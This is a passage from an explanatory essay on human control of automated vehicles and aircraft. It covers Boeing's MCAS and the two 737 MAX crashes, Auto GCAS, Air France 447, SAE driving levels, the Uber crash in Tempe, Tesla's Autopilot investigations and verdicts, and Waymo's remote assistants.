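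Aviation Today (1999) reported some pilots' arguments for soft limits. Ron Rogers, an A320 captain at an American pilots' union, conceded that more than 3.8 g might damage an aircraft, but added that "aircraft structural integrity is more severely compromised by terrain impact". These pilots cited the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747, who pulled well over 2.5 g to save it after it fell out of control over the Pacific in 1985. A defender of hard limits could reply that a computer limiting bank angle might have stopped the 747 from rolling over. Accident figures are unlikely to show which kind of limit is safer, because pilots rarely need to exceed one.

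Hard limits also depend on working sensors. Airbus (2023) explains that after a malfunction its aircraft drop from "normal law" to "alternate law", which has weaker protections, and the pilot must then keep the limits in mind.

### What MCAS did

Boeing 737 pilots still work the main controls through mechanical linkages. For the 737 MAX, Boeing fitted larger engines, which tended to push the nose up when the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing needed MCAS to make the MAX handle enough like earlier 737s that their pilots would need no simulator training, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report by Indonesia's accident investigators on the first of the two MAX crashes.

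On each flight, MCAS read the angle of attack from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the reading passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the *horizontal stabiliser*, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing first limited each command to 0.6 degrees, but raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed after flight tests. The stabiliser moved at about 0.27 degrees a second, so a full command took just over nine seconds. Two full commands without correction were enough to move the stabiliser to its nose-down limit.

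Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel, which move the same stabiliser. But if the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS issued another command, starting from wherever the pilots had left the stabiliser. If MCAS moved it 2 degrees each time and the pilots reversed only 1.5, it would be 4 degrees out of position after eight rounds. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would undo each command completely.

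### Lion Air flight 610

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which investigated the crashes, wrote that a third pilot in the cockpit's spare seat recognised what was happening and told the crew what to do. They used two *cutout switches* beside the thrust levers to disconnect the stabiliser's motor, and flew on to Jakarta adjusting the stabiliser with a hand wheel. The captain later reported some of the warnings, but not the use of the cutout switches.

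A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake, the standard stall warning, and it kept shaking for most of the flight. The two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. Boeing had intended the MAX to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings, but the software activated the alert only on aircraft with an optional gauge. About 20% of airlines had chosen the gauge, and Lion Air was not one of them.

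About two minutes after take-off the crew retracted the flaps, and MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, but didn't use the trim switches until MCAS had stopped. The crew then extended the flaps, which kept MCAS off, and later retracted them. The cockpit recording contains no discussion of why. Over the next six minutes MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the captain kept the aircraft flying by trimming the nose back up. Meanwhile the first officer searched for and read a checklist for unreliable airspeed, and answered an air traffic controller who gave the flight eight changes of heading.

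The captain then asked the first officer to take over, without mentioning how much trimming the aircraft needed. The stabiliser was at 5.4 units when the next nose-down command began. A unit is one degree, and lower numbers mean more nose-down. These are KNKT's figures for the last minute:

| Seconds before the recording ended | MCAS trims nose down | First officer trims nose up | Lowest stabiliser setting | First officer's pull on the column |
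|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 | Not given |
| 39 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 2.9 | 29 kg |
| 27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 37 kg |
| 11 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 | 42 kg |

The first officer pulled harder and harder but trimmed for less than half as long as MCAS did. The pull eventually exceeded 45 kg, above the 34 kg that American rules allow for a short effort with both hands. All 189 people on board died.

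The first officer's training records noted difficulty in handling aircraft, and KNKT lists this among the things that went wrong. But an airliner has to be safe with an average crew on a bad day, and the night before, a more experienced crew had taken 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find the solution, during which the system activated 12 times.

### Three ways to override MCAS

In theory, the pilots of a MAX had plenty of power over MCAS, but while it was active, pulling the column back no longer stopped the stabiliser from moving nose-down, as it had on earlier 737s. Boeing disabled this function because MCAS was meant to work when a pilot was pulling back. Pulling still raised the nose, but the stabiliser could keep pushing it down. The trim switches did stop the stabiliser, but MCAS started again five seconds later.

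The cutout switches stopped MCAS permanently, but pilots had to work out that they needed them. The switches were part of the checklist for a *runaway stabiliser*, which moves continuously. MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts and paused whenever the pilots trimmed, so it did not look like the fault they had trained for. The noise of the shaking control column may also have drowned out the trim wheels spinning beside them. MCAS was not in the manuals. Boeing had proposed leaving it out in 2016, arguing that it worked in the background and that existing procedures would deal with any fault, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted this.

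Boeing's safety assessment followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to a fault within three seconds. The American accident investigator, NTSB, examined this assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor fault that could trigger the movement, so the pilots did not also have to deal with a shaking column and disagreeing displays. KNKT adds that Boeing simulated an unwanted movement of only 0.6 degrees, never the full 2.5, although NTSB reports that pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator after the limit on the movement was raised.

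Boeing had some evidence against the three-second assumption. House investigators found that a Boeing test pilot who took more than 10 seconds to respond to an erroneous activation in 2012 concluded that the condition could be "catastrophic" (Fortune, 2020). Boeing nevertheless rated the hazard as "major", two categories lower, which allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor.

The second accident is a harder test of whether information would have been enough. In November 2018 the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual, telling pilots who encountered this fault to use the cutout switches and leave them in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that regulators, including Ethiopia's, required airlines to give pilots written instructions but not formal training.

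On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees. The crew discussed the cutout switches after the second MCAS command, and apparently used them. But they had not fully undone the earlier commands, so they still had to pull hard to stay level. The cutout had also disconnected their own trim switches, leaving only the hand wheel, which air loads on the tail can make very hard to turn at high speed. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* notes that the engines had stayed at take-off thrust. About 32 seconds before impact, the stabiliser responded to two brief presses of the trim switches, which suggests that someone had restored the power. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

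In 2022 the NTSB told the Ethiopian investigators that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures. This is compatible with its criticism of Boeing. A crew that reduced thrust, trimmed the nose up and only then cut power to the electric trim would probably have survived. But Boeing's safety case depended on nearly every crew doing this at low altitude amid several alarms, and two of the three crews that faced the fault in service did not.

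The redesigned MCAS depends much less on the crew. Boeing announced that the system would activate only if both sensors agreed, and only once in response to an erroneous reading. It also said the pilot could always overpower MCAS with the column. These changes brought MCAS closer to Boeing's principle that the pilot has final authority.

Responsibility for the deaths extended well beyond the pilots. KNKT does not assign blame or liability, but the House staff blamed Boeing's engineers and managers, as well as weak oversight by the FAA. The FAA revoked the certificate of the Florida workshop that had rebuilt the Lion Air sensor.

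### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Some aircraft take control from the pilot much more abruptly than MCAS did, with far better results. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls a fighter jet up when it is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force Research Laboratory developed it with Lockheed Martin and NASA (Weber, 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*). Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. This can happen when the pilot is disoriented, is looking at a target or passes out in a tight turn.

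The designers ranked three requirements. The first is to do no harm, so the system must not create a danger of its own, for example by acting on unreliable data. The second is not to impede the pilot, who may have good reason to fly fast and very low. Avoiding a collision comes third, because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them and so lose its protection.

To stay out of the pilot's way, the system waits until almost the last moment at which it can still recover. AFRL explains that it uses GPS and a digital map of the terrain, and compares the ground ahead with the aircraft's projected path. A simplified version of the calculation, for a dive towards flat ground, gives the height at which it must act:

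h = v·t·sin(a) + r·(1 − cos(a)) + m

Here v is the aircraft's speed, a is the dive angle, t is the time needed to roll the wings level and begin the pull, and m is a safety margin. The first term is the height lost before the pull begins, and the second is the height lost during it. The pull-up radius r is roughly v² / ((n − 1)·g), where g is 9.8 metres per second squared and n is the strength of the pull as a multiple of g.

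A jet diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses 100 metres during a one-second delay before the pull-up and about 137 metres during a 5 g pull-up. With a margin of 20 metres, the system must act at about 257 metres, some 2.6 seconds before impact. In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, it must act at about 700 metres. A warning at one fixed height would therefore come too late in some dives and be a nuisance in others. An alert pilot who meant to pull up would normally have started before the system had to act, so the software can assume that a pilot who hasn't needs help.

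Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground. The pilot can also override the system at any time, according to Defence Blog, but does not have to do anything for it to work, which is the main difference from MCAS. The designers of Auto GCAS planned for a pilot who might be unconscious, while Boeing relied on one who would diagnose a fault and correct it within seconds. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes a cockpit video of a rescue considered the fourth confirmed save.

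AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, though the page is undated and the total may have risen. The estimate that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes is AFRL's own, and AFRL helped to develop it. The count of saves also leaves out any occasions when the aircraft pulled up needlessly. Still, a pilot who is unconscious in a steep dive has very little chance without the system, so at least some of the saves are hard to dispute.

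Airlines could not use the system unchanged. A fighter can withstand a 5 g pull-up and its pilot is strapped in, but the same manoeuvre would exceed an airliner's design limits and throw unbelted passengers about the cabin. An airliner would have to start a gentler recovery much earlier, when it is less certain that the pilots have made a mistake.

### When the autopilot hands back control

On Air France flight 447, control passed the other way, from the automation to the pilots. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, and the flight controls switched to alternate law, a mode without the usual protection against a stall. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the sea less than five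 minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

The French investigators, whom the NTSB cites, found that the failure messages appeared one after another and did not help the crew identify the blocked probes or the right procedure. The NTSB saw a similarity with the MAX crews, who also had many symptoms and no clear statement of the cause. In both cases, a single fault set off several alarms, and the pilots had to work out the cause from them while flying. This is close to the situation Bainbridge warned about, in which the operator has to take over when the job is hardest.

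The computers withdrew the hard limits when they no longer had reliable data, so the limits had not failed in the ordinary sense. A limit based on false airspeed could have been dangerous, as MCAS later was when it acted on a false angle of attack. But a crew used to protection may find it hard to fly without it. Airbus says that since 2020 it has added more alerts and protections that remain available in alternate law.

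### Flying with fewer pilots

Both MAX crews and the crew of flight 447 had at least two pilots to share the work, and the Lion Air crew that survived had three in the cockpit. Manufacturers have nevertheless explored flying airliners with fewer pilots. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, distinguishes two proposals. In *extended minimum-crew operations*, one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. In *single-pilot operations*, only one pilot is on board for the whole flight.

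European research does not currently support either arrangement. A study for EASA, published in June 2025 and quoted by African Pilot, concluded that the first could not currently be shown to be as safe as normal two-pilot flying. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the reasons, including fatigue, a pilot falling ill and the lack of a colleague to check for mistakes. AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) reports that EASA wants more research and new cockpit technology before it goes further. EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*).

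A second pilot is useful partly because they can notice problems that nobody specified in advance. The third pilot on the Lion Air flight, for example, recognised a fault in a system that had been left out of the manuals. Auto GCAS, by contrast, handles one danger that its designers could define precisely. To replace a second pilot with a computer, a manufacturer would have to show that the computer could handle faults its designers had not foreseen, including faults in its own sensors.

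Automation has advanced faster in small aircraft, which often have only one pilot. *Emergency autoland* systems choose an airport, fly to it and land if the pilot cannot. AIN (2026) reported in its August issue on how they were reshaping the general aviation market, which covers most private and business flying. These systems have an easier standard to meet than a computer that replaces an airline pilot, because if the only pilot has collapsed, the alternative may be a passenger who has never landed an aircraft.

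## Cars that drive while the driver supervises

An emergency autoland system takes over from a pilot who has collapsed, but in a partly automated car, an ordinary motorist usually has to take over from the software when it fails. Motorists also have far less time than pilots. A driver may have two or three seconds, whereas the Lion Air crew struggled with MCAS for several minutes.

### Six levels of driving automation

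SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels in a standard called J3016. Regulators, carmakers and courts all use them.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed, but not both | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road constantly and steps in whenever necessary |
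| 3 | Does all the driving under certain conditions, and asks for help when it needs it | May stop watching, but must take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving under certain conditions, and stops safely by itself if something goes wrong | Can be a passenger |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could drive | Can be a passenger |

On a motorway, a level 2 car and a level 3 car may behave identically, both staying in their lane and slowing down for traffic. They differ in who has to notice that a lorry ahead has shed its load, a part of driving that SAE calls *object and event detection and response*. At level 2 this remains the driver's job, even if the car usually does it too. The driver is therefore on the loop, and neglects that job by reading a text message. At level 3 the car does the job, so the driver is out of the loop and may read the message until the car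 prompts them to take over.

A level describes how the manufacturer intended the driver and the car to divide the work, not how well the car drives. A car that goes a thousand miles without a mistake is still level 2 if the manufacturer relies on the driver to catch the next one.

### How many seconds a driver has

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle and only the driver can stop it. The time the driver has before they must start braking is:

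t = d/v − v/(2a)

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the car's speed and a is how hard it can brake. The first term is the time until impact if nobody brakes, and the second allows for the distance the car needs to stop. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the car reaches an obstacle 150 metres away in 5 seconds. If it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the second term is 1.9 seconds, which leaves the driver 3.1 seconds to look up, understand the problem and press the brake pedal.

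Drivers vary a great deal in how long they take to resume control. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers at motorway speed took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when the car asked them to take over. There was no emergency, so the slowest drivers would probably have been faster if they had seen a reason to hurry. The fastest times may also be misleading, because a driver can grab the wheel before understanding the traffic.

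Under the United Nations regulation on level 3 driving, a car that asks its driver to take over must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts to stop by itself. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 300 metres in ten seconds and needs another 56 to brake, so it would have to detect a hazard more than 350 metres away to give the driver ten seconds to respond and still stop in time. At 60 km/h, the distance is about 184 metres. A level 3 car therefore has to handle sudden hazards itself, and can give the driver ten seconds' notice only for things it can foresee, such as the end of the motorway.

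This is a large step for a manufacturer, so the first level 3 cars were limited. Honda leased 100 of them in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz started selling a level 3 system in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed in 2024. Both German systems initially worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h, so in practice they were usable only in traffic jams.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was driving itself with a system that Uber was testing. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise it, was in the driver's seat. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera that faced Vasquez.

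| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object and predicts that it will stay still | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Still looking down |
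| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will continue along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer round, and starts a one-second pause | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Ends the pause, sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
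| 0.02 | Disengages because the operator has turned the wheel | Steers left |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software did not predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its training prepared operators for jaywalkers.

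Uber had also restricted the car's braking. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second to check for a false alarm or let the operator take over, but it did not alert the operator when this pause began. After the pause, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even though hard braking would have softened the impact.

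The pause probably mattered a great deal. When it began, the car was going 43 mph and was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Police found in tests that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it in about 21 metres. If it had braked when the pause began, and the brakes had taken a quarter of a second to work, it would have hit her at roughly 17 mph instead of 39.

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed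 that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-created the crash with a dummy on a closed course and found that a standard car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

That left Vasquez to brake. When the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact, Herzberg was about 74 metres ahead and in plain view. By the formula above, a driver at that speed had about 2.7 seconds to start braking. The NTSB gives a stricter limit of 1.9 seconds, apparently because it subtracted the whole time the car needed to stop, although a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time. By either figure, an attentive operator would probably have had time, and the investigators concluded that she could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

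The backup driver was not attentive. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Records from a streaming service showed that her phone played a television programme for the whole trip. Her lawyers later said that the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging app on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

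Uber had made it easier for an operator to stop watching. Five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, after a new tablet made it simpler to record events. The operator had to both watch the road and record events, with no colleague in the car to notice if they picked up a phone. The cars had cameras that faced the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. The company had no safety division and no corporate safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, but had no experience in safety management.

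Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, which soon settled with Herzberg's family. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that once Uber had removed the second employee, a crash was only a matter of time.

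Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* classifies Uber's car as level 3 and discusses whether it was level 4. The system was designed to do all the driving on its mapped routes, which suggests level 4. But Vasquez had the duties of a level 2 driver. She had to watch constantly, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and intervene without waiting for a prompt from the car. Anyone judging her conduct needs to know what Uber required her to do, which can't be determined from the car's level.

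### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her main examples was the crash of Air France flight 447, after which much of the public blame fell on the pilots.

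Vasquez only partly fits this definition, because she had the power to prevent the crash. She had completed three weeks of training and had supervised the car on this route 73 times. She could take control at any moment by touching the brake or turning the wheel. The Lion Air pilots are a better example, because they were fighting a system that Boeing had left out of their manuals.

But Vasquez could prevent only this crash, while Uber could make all such crashes less likely. Vasquez had been on public roads for 39 minutes, past the half-hour limit on effective monitoring that Bainbridge cited. Given that limit, Uber should have expected some of its operators to stop watching. The limit only partly excuses Vasquez, because fading attention does not explain why she turned on a television programme. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to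 monitor a reliable machine too little.

Uber's next changes suggest that better safeguards had been practical all along. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car and installed a camera system that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. It also changed the frequency of its own radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

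Nobody knows whether other operators also looked at their phones, as Vasquez did, though Uber could have found out by watching its own footage. If they did, the arrangement of having a person supervise the car was mostly to blame, and if not, more of the blame was hers.

Elish's idea therefore works better here as a claim that the driver took a disproportionate share of the blame. Vasquez deserved some of it, but prosecutors charged only her, although Uber had more control over the risk. Uber still paid a settlement and lost its permission to test in Arizona, so Vasquez's conviction did not shield it from commercial harm. It is not clear that she shielded it from the criminal law either, because prosecutors had already decided not to charge the company when she pleaded guilty.

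### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for judging whether a machine is under "meaningful human control", a phrase they took from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) explains both conditions and applies them to Tesla's cars.

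*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it. For instance, if a driver wants the car to obey traffic rules, it should. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for what it does.

A car without a driver could meet both conditions if it responded to the right reasons and an engineer understood it and answered for it. Having a driver with both hands on the wheel doesn't guarantee that a car meets either condition.

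Uber's test car failed the tracking condition, since everyone involved presumably wanted it to avoid people in the road. But its one-second pause did respond to another human reason, Uber's wish to prevent violent braking for false alarms. Whether a car meets the condition therefore depends on whose reasons count and which take priority, and the basic condition does not specify either.

The tracing condition is harder to apply. Vasquez had been through the training and knew that her job was to intervene, so the car formally had a person who understood it and was responsible for it. But she was not ready to act. To be useful, the condition has to cover the person's state when the machine fails, as well as what they learned and agreed to beforehand.

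### What Tesla drivers told researchers

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a level 2 system, like the less capable Autopilot. When Tesla first gave selected owners a test version of Full Self-Driving, it warned them that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". They had to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to act immediately.

Suryana and colleagues, most of whom work at Delft University of Technology, analysed 99 interviews with Tesla drivers that members of the team had collected for an earlier study. They left out another four that were in German. The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average. The interviewers had not asked about meaningful human control, so the researchers looked for evidence of it in what the drivers had said about safety, trust and their own habits.

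The researchers searched the transcripts for mentions of four safety features: automatic emergency braking, collision warnings, blind-spot monitoring and automatic steering back into the lane. They judged whether each relevant passage showed that the feature had worked as Tesla described, and whether the driver felt safe and trusted it. More than 80% of the passages about blind-spot monitoring and lane-keeping were positive on both counts. The proportion was lower for emergency braking and collision warnings, the two features that matter most just before a crash.

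No driver in the interview passages felt positive about a feature that had failed to work as described. But interviews can reveal only the failures that drivers noticed, and a driver who trusts emergency braking may not discover that it fails in fog until they need it.

Suryana and colleagues took their criteria for tracing from Tesla's instructions. Drivers had to stay alert with both hands on the wheel, be able to correct the car and accept that they were responsible for it. The study found that drivers did not follow the safety instructions consistently, that their confidence varied, and that results differed between Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. The earlier study of these drivers had found people behaving like passengers and, in extreme cases, falling asleep at the wheel.

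One of the researchers' criteria counts keeping both hands on the wheel as evidence of knowledge, but a driver can know the rule and ignore it. A bigger problem is that they chose the driver as the person who must satisfy the tracing condition because Tesla assigns responsibility to the driver. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition allows that person to be a designer. By accepting the company's division of responsibility, the researchers could find that drivers fell short of the condition but not that Tesla did, which is the bias Elish warned about.

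The sample also limits the findings. Participants came mainly from Tesla groups on social media, so they were probably enthusiasts. Tesla had chosen who could test Full Self-Driving partly by safety score, so they may also have been more careful than most drivers. If even these drivers supervised inconsistently, there is little reason to expect the general public to do better.

### Regulators and Tesla

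Drivers who have agreed to supervise may not do it, so by 2023 Tesla was checking on them with a sensor that detected the pull of a hand on the steering wheel and a camera inside the car. A hand on the wheel is weak evidence of attention, since the driver may be looking at a phone in the other hand. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add more warnings, after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found that Tesla's checks might not be enough to prevent misuse.

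The agency has since turned to whether the car gives the driver enough information to supervise it. Tesla started removing radar from its cars in 2021, and Full Self-Driving now relies entirely on cameras. Sun glare, fog and dust can obscure a camera's view, so the car has software meant to detect poor visibility and alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which this software may have failed. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Some drivers therefore had much less than the 3.1 seconds in the motorway example.

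Tesla began to update the software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation, which then covered 3.2 million cars, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. A separate investigation, begun in October 2025, concerns more than 50 reports of Teslas breaking traffic laws while using Full Self-Driving.

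In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to Tesla for more information. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) raises the possibility that drivers in the nine crashes did not know that the system's view of the road was impaired, or did not know that they were responsible for intervening. Either would be a failure of tracing, but the remedies differ. A driver who doesn't know that the cameras' view is impaired needs an earlier alert, while one who doesn't know that they have to supervise may have paid more attention to the name "Full Self-Driving" than to the instructions. NHTSA also asked how much time passes between an alert and the system disengaging, and requested everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us".

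A driver who can see fog may still not know how badly it affects the car's cameras, particularly if the car has driven through lighter fog without trouble.

*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported in November on federal records of three further deadly crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was reportedly in use. The reported use does not establish that the software caused the crashes, and outsiders cannot easily check because the public records are redacted.

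### A jury divides the blame

George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's family, who then took Tesla to court. In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%, CBT News reported. The jury ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages to punish the company's conduct.

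The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, accepted that McGee had been negligent. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports his argument that Tesla let drivers behave recklessly because it did not disengage Autopilot as soon as they showed signs of distraction. But disengaging Autopilot when a driver looks away hands control to someone who isn't watching the road. It would be safer for the car to sound an alarm, slow down and stop if the driver did not respond, and then keep Autopilot off for a while.

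Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault and pointed out that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. An override gives the driver the final say, as Boeing's soft limits do for pilots, even when the driver is making a mistake. In a later Texas crash, a Tesla hit a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

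In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the Florida verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it would in effect require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending.

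In both the Key Largo and Tempe crashes, the person who was supposed to be watching was looking at or for a phone, and the company could have done more to keep them watching. The outcomes differed partly because a civil jury can divide fault into percentages, whereas a criminal court decides only whether the accused is guilty. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so no jury put a figure on its share of the fault.

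With a level 3 car, looking for a phone would not in itself be negligent if the car was driving in conditions it was designed for and had not alerted the driver to take over. Lawyers would argue about whether the car should have handled the situation without the driver, whether it alerted the driver in time, and what the driver did in the next ten seconds. A manufacturer that sells such a car gives up its simplest defence, that the driver should have been watching.

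## Driverless taxis and their remote assistants

A driverless taxi has no driver on board to take over when its software can't interpret a situation. It is a level 4 car, which has to stop safely by itself if something goes wrong. But a taxi that stopped in every uncertain situation would block a lot of streets, so the companies that run these cars employ people in offices, sometimes on another continent, to respond when the cars request help.

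The leading American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company. In its February 2026 statement *Advice, not control*, Waymo reported a fleet of 3,000 cars giving more than 400,000 rides a week.

### One request for help

In *remote assistance*, a distant person advises a vehicle, which keeps control of its own driving. In *remote driving*, the person directly steers, accelerates or brakes the vehicle. Most American driverless vehicle companies say they use only remote assistance. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, compares the assistants at Aurora, a driverless truck company, to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. He was answering a request that US senator Edward Markey sent to seven companies. Waymo's head of operations objected to a similar comparison between Waymo's assistants and aircraft dispatchers, because dispatchers follow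 a flight from start to finish, while the assistants usually deal with a car for a few seconds.

Motional, another of the seven, gave Markey an example. A car reaches a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls, stops, and sends an assistant a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest another, such as changing lanes twice to get round a blockage. Before moving, the car checks its surroundings again, and it stays put if something is in the way.

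At Waymo, the system sends each question from a car to an available assistant certified to answer that type of question. The car might ask whether it is clean or how to get around an obstacle. It keeps control while it waits, and according to Waymo's letter to Markey, it usually resolves the question before the assistant answers. Otherwise, the advice arrives within seconds, the car uses or rejects it, and the assistant becomes available to other cars. In a video that Waymo cites, a car waits to follow a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it.

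These assistants don't fit the usual loop positions well. They are out of the loop between requests, since Waymo does not ask them to watch the cars, but close to being in the loop when a stationary car is waiting for an answer. Because they don't monitor the cars, they avoid the task that Bainbridge thought people could not do, watching a screen for hours in case something happens. But they also start each request without having seen what led up to it, unlike the plant operators who came in early to get a feel for the process.

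### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time, or one for about every 43 cars, though some of the cars would have been parked or charging. Roughly half the assistants were in the Philippines and the rest were in Arizona and Michigan.

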